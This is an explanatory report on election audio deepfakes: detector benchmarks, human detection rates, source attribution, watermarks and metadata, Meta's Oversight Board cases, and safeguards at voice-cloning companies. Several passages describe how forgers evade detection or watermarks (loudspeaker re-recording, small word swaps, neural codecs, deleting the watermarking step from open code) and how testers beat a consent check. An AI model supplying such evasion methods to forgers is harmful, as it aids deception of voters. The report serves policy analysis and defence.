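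Detectors did even worse on social media recordings. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected real and fake clips of 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms. Eleven detectors had equal error rates between 40% and 50%, so most did little better than guessing. The researchers had to judge for themselves which clips were fake, and they counted those that the poster had labelled as AI or whose words clearly clashed with the speaker's known views. They would probably have missed a believable fake without a label, so the collection may contain few of the clips that matter most in an election.

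Commercial detectors have improved on this. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that a detector from their company, Neural Defend, had an equal error rate of 11% on the same social media clips. At its normal threshold, it caught 79% of the fakes and flagged 4% of the genuine clips. Its equal error rate was 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, a newer and harder benchmark than the 2019 one.

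| Detector | Equal error rate on a lab benchmark | Equal error rate on realistic recordings | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.8% | 49.6% (Brazilian deputies) | Gris and colleagues |
| DF-Arena-1B | 1.1% | 33.8% (Brazilian deputies) | Gris and colleagues |
| XLSR+AASIST | 0.15% | 49.4% (social media) | Li and colleagues |
| ML_SSLFG | 0.45% | 40.5% (social media) | Li and colleagues |
| ARCAS 290M | 0.14% | 11.1% (social media) | Selvarajan and colleagues |

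Gao, Postiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbed Public Voices (P2V)*, also found that 22 recent detectors lost 43% of their performance on noisy clones of public figures. In *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud*, Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz (2026) found that detectors trained on the standard benchmarks did poorly on a set of 352 fraudulent videos from online scams and 590 genuine clips.

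Researchers disagree about whether better training data can close the gap. Gajewska and colleagues improved their results only a little by adding noise and compression to their training clips, but a lot by adding recordings from actual scams. *Fake Speech Wild* (2025) reports an average equal error rate of 3.5% with recordings from four media platforms added to the training data. In Microsoft's tests, a system with 3.6 million parameters, trained partly on fakes sent through real phone calls, did better than systems about 90 times its size trained only on lab recordings.

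*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that the differences between real and synthetic speech change with the generator and the recording conditions, so a detector learns little that carries over to new cases, and collecting a few more datasets won't fix this. Li and colleagues found some support for this view. When they trained a detector only on the *Fake Speech Wild* recordings, its equal error rate on their own social media clips was 37%. Neural Defend reports an equal error rate of 11% on those clips without any tuning for them, which suggests that the paper's argument is overstated. But Neural Defend's detector still missed a fifth of the fakes. It gave half of those a score below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a lower threshold would not have caught them.

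### Compression, telephones and small edits

Compression can cause a detector to flag a genuine recording as fake. In the Brazilian study, DF-Arena flagged 19% of genuine recordings after MP3 compression and 95% after conversion to OGG. WhatsApp also stores voice messages as OGG files, though perhaps with a different compression method. Processing genuine recordings with a program that cleans up noisy speech led the detector to flag 99% of them. A journalist who cleans up a leaked recording before testing it could therefore cause the detector to flag it as fake even if it is genuine.

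Noise makes fake audio harder to detect. When Gris and colleagues added loud background chatter, the detector missed 22% of the fakes it had previously caught.

Developers can prepare a detector for ordinary telephone compression. The detector ARCAS had an equal error rate of at most 0.35% under every type of compression in the ASVspoof 5 benchmark, including the types used by old mobile networks. Playing a clone through a loudspeaker and re-recording it is a bigger problem. ARCAS caught 99.8% of recent voice clones in their original files, but only 58% after researchers re-recorded them this way.

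Microsoft found a similar but smaller difference in live calls. Eighty volunteers acted out genuine and fraudulent conversations with call-centre agents, using cloning tools they chose themselves and a range of phones. With false alarms held at 1%, the best overall system caught 88% of the fakes that callers fed directly into the phone and 76% of those they played through a loudspeaker. The Biden robocall resembled the direct feed, since calling equipment sends a sound file straight into the network. A loudspeaker would suit someone forging a secretly recorded conversation, because it makes the fake harder to detect and listeners already expect poor sound.

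Small edits are the hardest to detect. Gris and colleagues had a language model choose the smallest change that would alter a speech's meaning, such as "approved" to "rejected", and replaced only those words. DF-Arena caught 9% of these clips, partly because it examines only the first four seconds of a recording. Moving the four-second window along the whole clip raised the rate to only 16%. In another collection, ARCAS caught 4% of the fakes when the synthetic part was under a tenth of the clip. These detectors judge a file as a whole, and a few false words barely change the average. A low score is therefore poor evidence that nobody has tampered with a recording, which matters for cases like the Manipur tapes.

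The Slovak clip was a fake conversation, a form that detector developers have rarely studied. *Multi-Speaker Conversational Audio Deepfake* (Ahmed, Janeja and Purushotham, 2026) presents a test for such fakes, made up of 2,830 real and synthetic two-person conversations. Two newer detectors caught 84% and 83% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the real conversations. An older one caught 93% but flagged almost half of the real ones. The fakes came from only two generators, and the detectors were trained and tested on clips from both, an advantage AFP's fact-checker did not have with the Slovak recording.

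### Languages and speakers

No language is consistently hard for every detector. In tests by Li and colleagues, AASIST had an equal error rate of 16% on French, while another detector had 80%, meaning that it usually labeled real French speech as fake and fake speech as real. *BabelFake* (2026) likewise found no consistent ranking of languages for detectors of fake videos with sound. The differences seem to depend on each detector's design and training data.

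Error rates can be large for any one detection product. On social media clips, ARCAS's equal error rate was 2% for Spanish, 9% for English, 15% for Hindi, and 29% for both Portuguese and Russian, though the collection had only 44 Russian fakes. In a separate test, it flagged 22% of genuine Polish speech as fake.

In tests on Indian languages, detection depended heavily on the recordings. The detector ARCAS caught all but 17 of 741,594 synthetic clips in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, but those clips came from three known tools and had not passed through social media. It caught only 79% of Hindi fakes from social media. The larger collection contains no genuine speech, so it cannot be used to measure how often ARCAS would mistake a real Indian speaker's voice for a fake.

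Gender and regional accent had little effect on detection in Brazil. DF-Arena's equal error rate differed by 2.9 percentage points between men and women and by 2.3 points between the country's regions, while the share of fakes it caught varied by 52 points between cloning tools. An earlier audit of six detectors, which Gris and colleagues cite, found that most were biased by gender, age or accent, and that they more often flagged genuine recordings of men as fake.

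### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 clips, 100 of them fake, with a detector that misclassifies 10% of the fakes and 10% of the genuine clips. It flags 90 fakes and 990 genuine clips, so only about 8% of its 1,080 alarms are correct.

If *p* is the share of clips that are fake, *h* the share of fakes caught and *f* the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged, the share of alarms that are correct is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Because genuine clips far outnumber fakes, *f* affects this share the most. With ARCAS's results on social media, about 16% of alarms would be correct.

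Commercial detectors differ widely in their error rates. Podonos runs a leaderboard for them because, according to its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, sellers all advertise about 99% accuracy on tests they control. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 results for 28 detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half of them fake. Neural Defend's own products came first and flagged 0.1% of the genuine clips as fake. Pindrop's flagged 6.2% of the genuine clips and missed 3.7% of the fakes, while Hive's missed 30.5% of the fakes. Reality Defender's flagged 53.7% of the genuine clips it accepted for analysis.

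Journalists and researchers had relied on Hive for the Maharashtra recordings and on Reality Defender for the Starmer and Thiagarajan clips. The 2026 results make Reality Defender's 75% score for the Starmer clip look like weak evidence, but they don't prove that the earlier verdicts were wrong, because the products may have changed and the test used clean speech. The leaderboard is also imperfect evidence, because most sellers now run the test themselves, submit their answers and see their results before deciding whether to publish them.

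A detector's alarms are more reliable for fact-checkers than for a platform that scans everything, because people usually have a reason to doubt a clip before sending it to a fact-checker. If half the clips fact-checkers receive are fake, the detector with a 10% error rate is right in 90% of its alarms. The same detector can be nearly useless for scanning every upload.

Requiring several detectors to agree, as India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit does before it consults outside experts, reduces false alarms. If three detectors each erred on 10% of both fake and genuine clips, and their errors were unrelated, then in a set of 10,000 clips containing 100 fakes, all three would flag 73 of the fakes and about 10 genuine clips, so 88% of the joint alarms would be right. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because detectors trained on similar data tend to fail on the same recordings.

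### How well people do

On clean clips, people are worse than good software at telling real speech from fake. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people in an online game. In each round, players heard one English clip, which was genuine half the time, and judged whether it was real or fake. They recognised 71% of the fakes overall, 61% of those made with commercial cloning services, and 64% of the genuine clips. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells both voice cloning and detection.

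Players improved a little with practice, from 67% right in their first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen, as the game revealed the answer each time. Native English speakers had no significant advantage. Müller and Choong also cite a review of 56 studies in which people detected audio fakes 62% of the time.

The decline since 2021 is more surprising. In a similar game that year, 472 people correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 73% of the genuine clips. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. That is plausible, and it would help politicians who deny genuine recordings. But some of the genuine clips in the 2026 game were noisier recordings found online, and they may have sounded stranger if the earlier game used cleaner speech.

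The players also judged voices without any context. The three New Hampshire voters who sued Kramer all recognised the Biden call as fake, but they knew his voice well and had good reason to doubt that he would discourage his own supporters from voting.

### Naming the tool

Tracing a clip to a tool works much like detecting a fake, but with more possible answers. *Anchoring the Unknown* (Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained speech model to reduce each clip to 1,024 numbers, which act as coordinates. Training places clips from the same generator close together and creates a reference point for each generator. The program attributes a new clip to the generator with the nearest reference point, or labels it unknown if it lies too far from all of them.

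One method correctly identified the system behind 99.8% of clips from 110 known systems. The researchers had first grouped versions of the same generator together because they are hard to tell apart. A match may therefore identify a family of software but not the version used.

Tracing is weakest for clips from unknown generators. A program that must choose from a fixed list will always pick a generator on it, even when the real source is missing, and could wrongly implicate a company. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) explains that such programs break down on new generators. Adding an "unknown" option reduces the problem. In *Towards Reliable Audio Deepfake Attribution and Model Recognition* (2025), Di Pierno, Allegra and colleagues have their program return "unknown" whenever its confidence is too low. Neamtu and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on clips from unknown generators,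 compared with 45% for an earlier method. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) reports that its approach rejected several unfamiliar generators but failed on others.

*Advancing Zero-Shot Open-Set Speech Deepfake Source Tracing* (2025) describes a method that stores a fingerprint of each generator and compares new clips with it. Investigators can add a new generator by collecting samples of its output, but only if they know about the tool and can use it, which rules out tools built or modified in private.

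Neamtu and colleagues leave noisy and compressed real-world recordings to future work, but an investigator would usually have only that kind.

### Pindrop and the Biden call

The best-known attempt to identify a tool from a poor recording involved the fake Biden call. Pindrop, which sells voice-security and detection software, published its analysis four days after the calls went out. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024), by the company's chief executive, describes the steps.

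The software took a 39-second recording, removed silence and noise, and reduced it to telephone quality. It then scored 155 quarter-second segments on a scale from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). The scores dropped below the threshold of 0.3 after the first two seconds and stayed there. The strongest signs of synthesis were in phrases with many hissing consonants, such as "preference" and "difference", and in sentences Biden is unlikely ever to have said. There were few signs of synthesis in "What a bunch of malarkey", which is a real catchphrase of his.

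To identify the tool, Pindrop reduced the recording to a "fakeprint", a short list of numbers that captures the traces a generator leaves. It compared this with the output of 122 text-to-speech systems and found a 99% likelihood that the source was ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components". It also concluded that the forger had started from written text, which is consistent with the script Kramer emailed.

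Paul Carpenter, the magician who made the recording, later confirmed that he had used ElevenLabs. *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Pindrop had identified the tool about a month before he spoke publicly, so his public account could not have influenced its finding.

This is still only one success, and a company published it to advertise its product. The 99% is the program's confidence in this match and doesn't measure how often such matches are wrong. ElevenLabs was a popular service, so a well-informed guess might have been right too. In a later analysis of other election fakes, Pindrop named ElevenLabs as the most likely source but also pointed to a rival, PlayHT.

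Pindrop's second piece of evidence, an 84% score from ElevenLabs' own classifier, is weak. The classifier estimates whether a clip came from the company's software. Tuquero ran a copy of the recording from the New Hampshire attorney general's office through it and got 2%. According to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024), a moderator in the company's support channel said the classifier works only on the original file, and Balasubramaniyan agreed. Only recordings of the phone call were available at first, so neither result means much. Of the other free tools Tuquero tried, one labeled the voice "likely human", one gave a 69.7% likelihood of AI, and one returned an error.

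### Watermarks and signed metadata

Detectors look for traces that generators leave by accident. Watermarks and provenance metadata are added deliberately, so they can be much easier to read if they survive.

A watermark is a faint signal that software hides beneath louder sounds in synthetic speech. A matching program can detect it even after someone has renamed the file or removed its label. Each program usually recognises only one company's watermark, so a journalist may have to try several. If none of them finds a watermark, the clip could still be either genuine or synthetic.

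Provenance metadata accompanies the audio file but isn't part of the sound. Under the main standard, from the industry group Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the software that makes or edits a recording attaches a record of what it did and a code calculated from the content, then signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since. The signature doesn't prove that the words are true or that the person who recorded them was honest.

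Metadata is easy to lose. Many platforms and messaging apps convert uploaded files, and the new copy may not include the metadata. It is also lost when someone records a clip from a loudspeaker or plays it into a phone call, so none could have reached the people who answered the Biden robocall.

A watermark is part of the sound, so it can survive copying and some compression. But compression discards details that listeners hardly notice, and watermarks are placed in those same details. An ordinary phone line removes any part of the signal outside a narrow band of frequencies, roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. Background noise and changes of speed can also make a watermark unreadable. A forger can also pass the clip through a neural codec, software that reduces speech to a compact code and rebuilds it, and the rebuilt version may keep the voice but lose the watermark.

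A watermark can also make a genuine recording look synthetic if a forger can run the recording through software that adds one. This would help a politician who wants to deny the recording. Signed metadata could protect genuine recordings by showing when and on which device somebody made them, but a person who leaks a secret conversation may not want to identify the phone that recorded it.

Watermarks and metadata are largely ineffective for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The software usually adds the watermark in a separate step after producing the speech. Resemble AI's free model Chatterbox works this way, and a user who can edit the published code can delete that step. Developers can instead train a model to produce watermarked speech directly, but users can retrain the model until the watermark weakens. Metadata is even easier to avoid, because the user can save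 the file without it.

The European Union requires by law that synthetic audio carry a machine-readable mark. A commercial service can add the mark on its own servers, where customers cannot switch it off. No one can enforce the marking in this way when a forger clones a voice on a laptop with Qwen3-TTS or Zyphra's model.

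## What did social media platforms and voice-cloning companies do?

Forgers can strip or avoid watermarks and metadata, so cloned audio often reaches platforms with nothing in the file to mark it as cloned. To act before a vote, a platform needs a rule that covers audio, a way to find the clip and someone to judge it. Meta's record is the best documented because the company set up the Oversight Board, an outside panel that publishes long rulings on disputed posts. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the board's policy recommendations.

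### A rule that left out audio

When the Slovak clip appeared in September 2023, Meta's manipulated-media policy applied only to AI-made videos that showed people saying words they had never said. Meta removed such videos, but the policy did not cover audio-only recordings.

The Board examined the policy in a case about a seven-second altered video of President Biden, which involved no cloned voice. A Facebook user posted it in May 2023. In the original footage, Biden places an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had told him to, and kisses her on the cheek. The edit looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to touch her improperly, and the caption called him a paedophile.

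In February 2024 the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the post broke no rule, since nobody had used AI and the clip showed a false action, not false words. But it called the rule incoherent and objected that it depended on how somebody had made a clip instead of the harm the clip might do. Most phones can edit video, and an ordinary edit can mislead as badly as an AI fake. The Board recommended that Meta:

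- cover audio, and invented actions as well as invented words, whatever the editing method
- state which harms the policy should prevent, such as interference with voting
- stop removing altered media that breaks no other rule, and label every identical copy instead

The Oversight Board warned Meta that fake audio can mislead people at least as much as fake video because it offers fewer signs of forgery. The Board repeated that warning in its June 2025 ruling, *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*.

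### Labels instead of removal

Meta promised to carry out all three of the Oversight Board's recommendations, according to the Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*. Meta's head of content policy announced labels for a wider range of video, audio and images in *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* (Bickert, 2024). The labels first appeared in May 2024 as "Made with AI" and were changed to "AI info" that July.

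The change extended Meta's rules to fake audio, but it also made a label the usual response, whereas fake videos had previously faced removal. Meta still removes posts that interfere with voting, such as those giving false information about polling places. It might therefore have removed a Facebook post of the Biden robocall, while an invented confession like the Slovak one would get a label at most.

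There is a good argument for labeling a suspect recording instead of deleting it. Even experts may disagree about whether a recording is genuine, as they did about one of the Thiagarajan clips, and a label lets a platform tell users about that doubt.

Meta has three labels, and the two stronger ones require a judgment by its staff.

| Label | Condition | How audio receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Meta finds a standard AI marker in an image, or the user declares the use of AI | Only if the user declares it |
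| High Risk | Reliable signs of digital alteration, and a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter | Staff decide |
| High Risk AI | The same, plus reliable signs that somebody used AI | Staff decide |

None of these labels makes a post less visible or keeps it out of recommendations. People who try to reshare an image or video with a "High Risk" label may see a warning first, but not when they share it as an Instagram story or a Facebook reel.

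Detecting synthetic audio was the weak point. In February 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the company "can't yet detect" AI-generated audio or video, according to Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group. Meta told the Board the same thing more than a year later, in the Kurdistan case. Meta could read the markers that many companies place in AI-generated images, but it relied on users to disclose AI-generated audio, and someone who clones a politician's voice to deceive voters will not disclose it.

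Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that users saw "AI info" labels more than 380 billion times on Facebook and more than a trillion times on Instagram between 1 and 29 October 2024. They clicked on a label or took some other action about once in every 15,000 views. Meta gives no separate count for audio and no estimate of how much AI content went unlabelled. Since image markers trigger the label automatically, most of the total could be harmless pictures.

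### The alleged vote-rigging call in Iraqi Kurdistan

Iraqi Kurdistan elected its parliament on 20 October 2024. Less than two weeks earlier, a news outlet funded by and affiliated with the Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP) posted two minutes of audio that it called a "recorded conversation" between Bafel and Qubad Talabani, brothers and leaders of the rival Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK). The outlet has about four million Facebook followers.

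The two voices spoke English, with subtitles in English and Sorani Kurdish. One said that the PUK was guaranteed at least 30 seats but had to "get rid" of 11 seats that the KDP had been using to its advantage. The other agreed and stressed that the victory had to look legitimate. The Board thought the English might be meant for diplomats and election observers.

The post drew about 200,000 views. Meta's handling of it went as follows:

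1. A user reported it as misinformation on the day it appeared. Meta's system gave the report low priority and closed it automatically.
2. A separate system, which looks for posts likely to go viral, flagged it for review. Meta closed that case too, because the post was not spreading fast enough.
3. A second user reported it. Meta closed the report, and then rejected the user's appeal on the basis of a score from a classifier, a program that sorts content automatically.
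4. The user appealed to the Oversight Board. A day later Meta identified other posts with the same audio, on the outlet's Facebook and Instagram pages and the KDP's own Facebook page.

Meta's special team for this election searched daily for voter interference and impersonation of candidates, and found three posts that together had more than 1.5 million views. Meta sent them to a news organisation outside Kurdistan and to a member of its Trusted Partner network of civil society groups and researchers that advise the company. Both noted that the conversation was stilted and lacked natural pauses and reactions, that the background sound was disjointed, and that detection tools had flagged the clip. Meta labelled the three posts "High Risk" but did not label the fourth, which the user had reported.

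Meta said it did not label every copy because some people might be sharing the audio to debunk it. That concern is reasonable in general, but it does not apply to this post, because the same outlet had posted it with a caption presenting the conversation as genuine, and some commenters believed it.

On 19 June 2025, eight months after the election, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to label the post. The Board called the failure to label every copy "incoherent and unjustifiable", because people who see a label on some copies may trust the unlabelled ones. It recommended labelling all posts with the same manipulated media and showing the labels in the language each person uses on the platform. Facebook offered menus but not manipulation labels in Sorani Kurdish. The Board also asked why a company with Meta's expertise sends suspicious recordings to outsiders instead of testing them itself.

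The outlet told the Board that it had shared the recording as a local news item, without comment, after a political party released it.

Meta labelled its response to both recommendations "implementing in part". It says in *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025) that its staff now consider "banking" a clip when they give it a high-risk label. If they do, Meta keeps a reference copy so that it can find duplicates and label them too, except where the post clearly debunks or condemns the clip. This is an improvement, and it would have covered the Kurdish post. But the Board had asked for labels on identical or similar copies, and Meta committed only to identical ones, so a copy that has been trimmed or had background noise added might not be matched.

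Meta said that its labels are available in more than 70 languages and that it would look for ways to add more, but it did not promise a label in Sorani Kurdish.

### The end of fact-checking in the United States

Meta's label on the Slovak clip had depended on AFP, one of the outside fact-checkers it paid. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which X already used. Volunteers write notes adding context to posts, and a note appears publicly if enough contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Meta's American rules describe Community Notes as "beginning in the United States". Fact-checkers in other countries kept working with the company, and *Oversight Board permits manipulated Duterte video on Facebook* (Gülen, 2025) reported in November 2025 that an expansion of the notes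 abroad was still under review.

Community notes work better on some fakes than others. Volunteers can quickly link to a candidate's denial or to news coverage, and a system without paid staff can cover more posts. But volunteers have little to cite when a fake is of a supposedly secret conversation, and people from opposing parties are least likely to agree just before an election. Meta also doesn't penalize posts that receive notes, whereas it showed fewer people the posts that fact-checkers had rated false.

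The older programme also had gaps. No Kurdish-language fact-checkers were available during the 2024 election. In the Philippines, Meta queued a misleading protest video for fact-checkers and temporarily showed it lower in people's feeds, but nobody reviewed it. Critics say the decision to drop American fact-checkers also reduced the Oversight Board's influence, according to The National (2025).

### Later rulings and what they took

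The Philippine video is the Oversight Board's clearest later case about sound. Someone added chants of "Duterte" and *Bayan Ko*, a song from the Filipino protests against martial law in the 1980s, to footage of a protest in Serbia. The result looked like a rally in the Netherlands for former president Rodrigo Duterte, whom the authorities had just sent there to face the International Criminal Court. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* puts the video's audience at about 100,000. In November 2025 the Board ruled that the video could stay up because it made no false claims about voting, but that Meta should have given it a "High-Risk" label.

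The most extensive demands followed a case from the Israel-Iran war, in which a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-made video of destroyed buildings in Haifa. The video drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta reviewed none of the reports. AFP had already found a very similar TikTok video to be false, but Meta did not apply that finding to this post. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, from March 2026, concludes that self-disclosure and rare reviews by Meta's policy team cannot keep up with the volume of AI content. The Board asked for separate rules on AI-generated material, better tools for detecting it in audio and other formats, and a published explanation of the penalties for failing to disclose it. It also noted reports that Meta did not consistently label the output of its own AI tools.

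Meta said it welcomed the Oversight Board's decision and would act on identical content where technically possible, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* reported. In August 2026, the company's rules still relied on disclosure. Meta said people must declare "realistic-sounding audio" that has been digitally created or altered, and may face penalties if they don't.

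Another Oversight Board case ended without a ruling. In November 2025, a Hungarian political page posted an eight-second, apparently AI-generated video of Péter Magyar, then the main opposition leader, complaining about campaign robocalls. Hundreds of users reported it, and Meta decided that it needed no label, according to the Board's *Public Comments Portal*. The Board took up the case, but the user deleted the post, and by then Magyar was prime minister. According to the Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), it could no longer review the post. Users can evidently avoid an unfavourable ruling by deleting their posts.

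EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, used the Hungarian case to argue that Meta's threshold for labelling clips is too high. It wanted Meta to label any clip that might reasonably mislead a significant part of the public, instead of only when the risk is "particularly high".

The next ruling supported that criticism. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an album containing a fake video of a Labour councillor in Scotland, in which she seemed to excuse rape by refugees. The album also contained footage of a protester with apparently AI-generated audio of him praising Antifa, a left-wing anti-fascist movement. The councillor reported the video, but Meta never had a person review her report. After the Board took the case, the company still thought the video needed neither removal nor a label. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) explains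 that the video seemed meant as comedy and was therefore unlikely to deceive many people.

On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the councillor video as hate speech against refugees. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), a majority held that deception alone would not have justified removal, though it would have required a "High Risk AI" label. Some members preferred the weaker "AI Info" label. Others would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few labels. Meta's harassment rules gave the councillor less protection from fake imagery than a private person would have, because they treat elected officials as public figures and make little allowance for a local politician with no press office.

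The Oversight Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026). That ruling and a second case, about a young Muslim campaigner, led to nine recommendations, which Meta had 60 days to answer. Among other things, the Board asked Meta to impose heavier penalties on accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content and to publish data on when it applies its labels.

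| Post | Human review at Meta before the Board took the case | Outcome at the Board | Time from post to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, looped video | Yes, on appeal | Stays up; rewrite the policy | About 9 months |
| Kurdistan, Talabani audio | No | Label | About 8 months |
| Philippines, added protest sound | Yes, on appeal | Stays up, but needed a label | About 8 months |
| Haifa, war video | No | Label | Almost 9 months |
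| Hungary, Magyar video | Not reported | Dropped after deletion | No ruling |
| Scotland, councillor video | No | Removal for hate speech | About 10 months |

The Board picks disputes that raise wider questions, so these six cases are not a random sample and cannot be used to estimate how often Meta gets such decisions wrong. The cases show that the Board is far too slow to help during a campaign, so its value is in changing the rules before the next one.

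### TikTok, YouTube, X, Telegram and WhatsApp

No other large platform has a comparable body that orders it to explain individual decisions. Evidence about the others comes mainly from their published rules and from the cases that journalists and fact-checkers happened to follow.

TikTok and YouTube also rely on disclosure. In 2023 TikTok began requiring users to label realistic AI-made scenes, and it prohibited fake endorsements by public figures. In May 2024 it started reading provenance metadata in uploads made with other companies' tools, at first only for images and video, with audio to follow. YouTube's disclosure rule, introduced in March 2024, explicitly covers cloning someone's voice to narrate a video, and YouTube said it would label videos about elections more prominently. People whose voices have been imitated can also ask YouTube to remove the video on privacy grounds.

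YouTube and TikTok have both removed or restricted fake political audio, including the Terry Gou clips in Taiwan on YouTube and the Slovak recording on TikTok. But the fake Starmer recording about Liverpool was spreading on TikTok again two years after the press exposed it. This is a worse failure than missing the first upload, because matching a known fake is much easier than recognising a new one.

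X has had a rule against deceptive synthetic media since 2020. The company may label or remove a clip likely to cause harm, and it relies heavily on Community Notes. But it left up the first fake recording of Starmer after Labour officials asked for its removal. In July 2024 its owner, Elon Musk, reposted a video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris without its maker's statement that it was a parody. Moderators are unlikely to enforce the rule strictly when their employer shares such material himself.

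Telegram's terms of service prohibit scams, calls to violence and illegal pornography on its public channels, but they had no general ban on faked recordings when the Slovak clip spread there. In September 2024 the company said it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Whether this would cover someone who posted a fake recording depends on the request and local law.

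WhatsApp, which Meta owns, cannot inspect private messages in the same way because encryption lets only the sender and recipients read or hear them. Instead, it limits forwarding. Since 2020, a message that people have already forwarded many times can go to only one chat at a time. This slows the spread of a fake without anyone having to judge whether it is real, but it slows genuine recordings and fact-checks equally.

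Outside tests of the labels are rare. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with provenance metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and the notice was in the description. The test covered just one video and no audio clips, but it was an easy case because the metadata identified the video as AI-made.

### What the Munich accord promised

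On 16 February 2024, less than four weeks after the Biden robocall, 20 technology companies announced a joint agreement at the Munich Security Conference. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X among them. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 27.

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio that fakes the voice of a candidate or election official, or that gives voters false information about how to vote. For audio, the signatories promised to keep investing in ways to record where it came from and to work towards attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI-generated recordings. They also agreed to try to detect deceptive content on their platforms and respond appropriately,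 which might include telling people that a clip was AI-generated "where we can detect it".

That last condition required Meta to do almost nothing about synthetic audio, since Clegg had said ten days earlier that the company could not detect it. The other commitments are worded nearly as cautiously. A company could keep a promise to "work toward" something without ever finishing it, and the commitments ran only through 2024.

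The accord also did not cover several routes that fake audio had already taken. Its detection and response commitments applied only to content on the signatories' platforms "intended for public distribution", which left out private WhatsApp groups. No telephone company signed, and neither did Telegram. The accord excluded models meant mainly for business customers, and it covered open models only from companies that signed.

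A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It used companies' 2024 replies to Senator Mark Warner, their reports on the accord's website and their answers to its own questions. About 85% had replied to Warner, but fewer than half had filed a report on the website, and only 12 of the 27 companies answered the Brennan Center. On average, the reports addressed two-thirds of the eight commitments.

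Six companies replied on all three occasions: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Meta and X did not. X told Warner that its safety teams remained alert to manipulation but did not describe what those teams did. Other companies gave more detail. Google, for example, reported specific spending on media literacy and a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers.

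The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that it assumed companies reported in good faith. It checked none of their statements, so it measured how well they reported. The accord gave outsiders no right to audit companies and set no common measures, such as the number of cloned voices found or the time taken to label them. A company with weak safeguards and a careful report could therefore have scored better than one with strong safeguards that did not reply. The Brennan Center proposed that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

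### Safeguards at the voice-cloning companies

ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the Biden robocalls within a week of the calls going out, after Pindrop had matched the voice to the company's software. Fortune reported the suspension, and ElevenLabs said it took misuse of its tools very seriously.

Voice-cloning companies can act before a fake is made by refusing to clone certain voices. In early 2024 ElevenLabs introduced what it called "no-go voices", starting with candidates for US president and British prime minister. Software compares a customer's sample with the voices on the list and blocks a match. The list protects only the people on it, and new candidates appear in every election. To protect Michal Šimečka in Slovakia or Mahamudu Bawumia in Ghana, the company would have had to add them before their campaigns.

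In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six popular voice-cloning tools on the voices of eight American, British and European politicians. The tools produced convincing false statements in 193 of 240 attempts, about 80%. Only ElevenLabs had a block on politicians' voices, and it protected the American and British politicians better than the European ones. The companies may have blocked more voices since then.

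Consent checks are meant to protect everyone, famous or not. Of the six companies in the Consumer Reports comparison, ElevenLabs, Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT asked customers only to confirm that they had the right to clone a voice, so anyone willing to lie could pass. Resemble AI required a live recording for a first clone, but the testers defeated this check by playing an existing recording through a computer's loudspeaker. Descript required the speaker to record a consent statement. This is harder to fake because a politician is unlikely to have read out that exact text, but a forger could produce it with a clone made with another company's tool.

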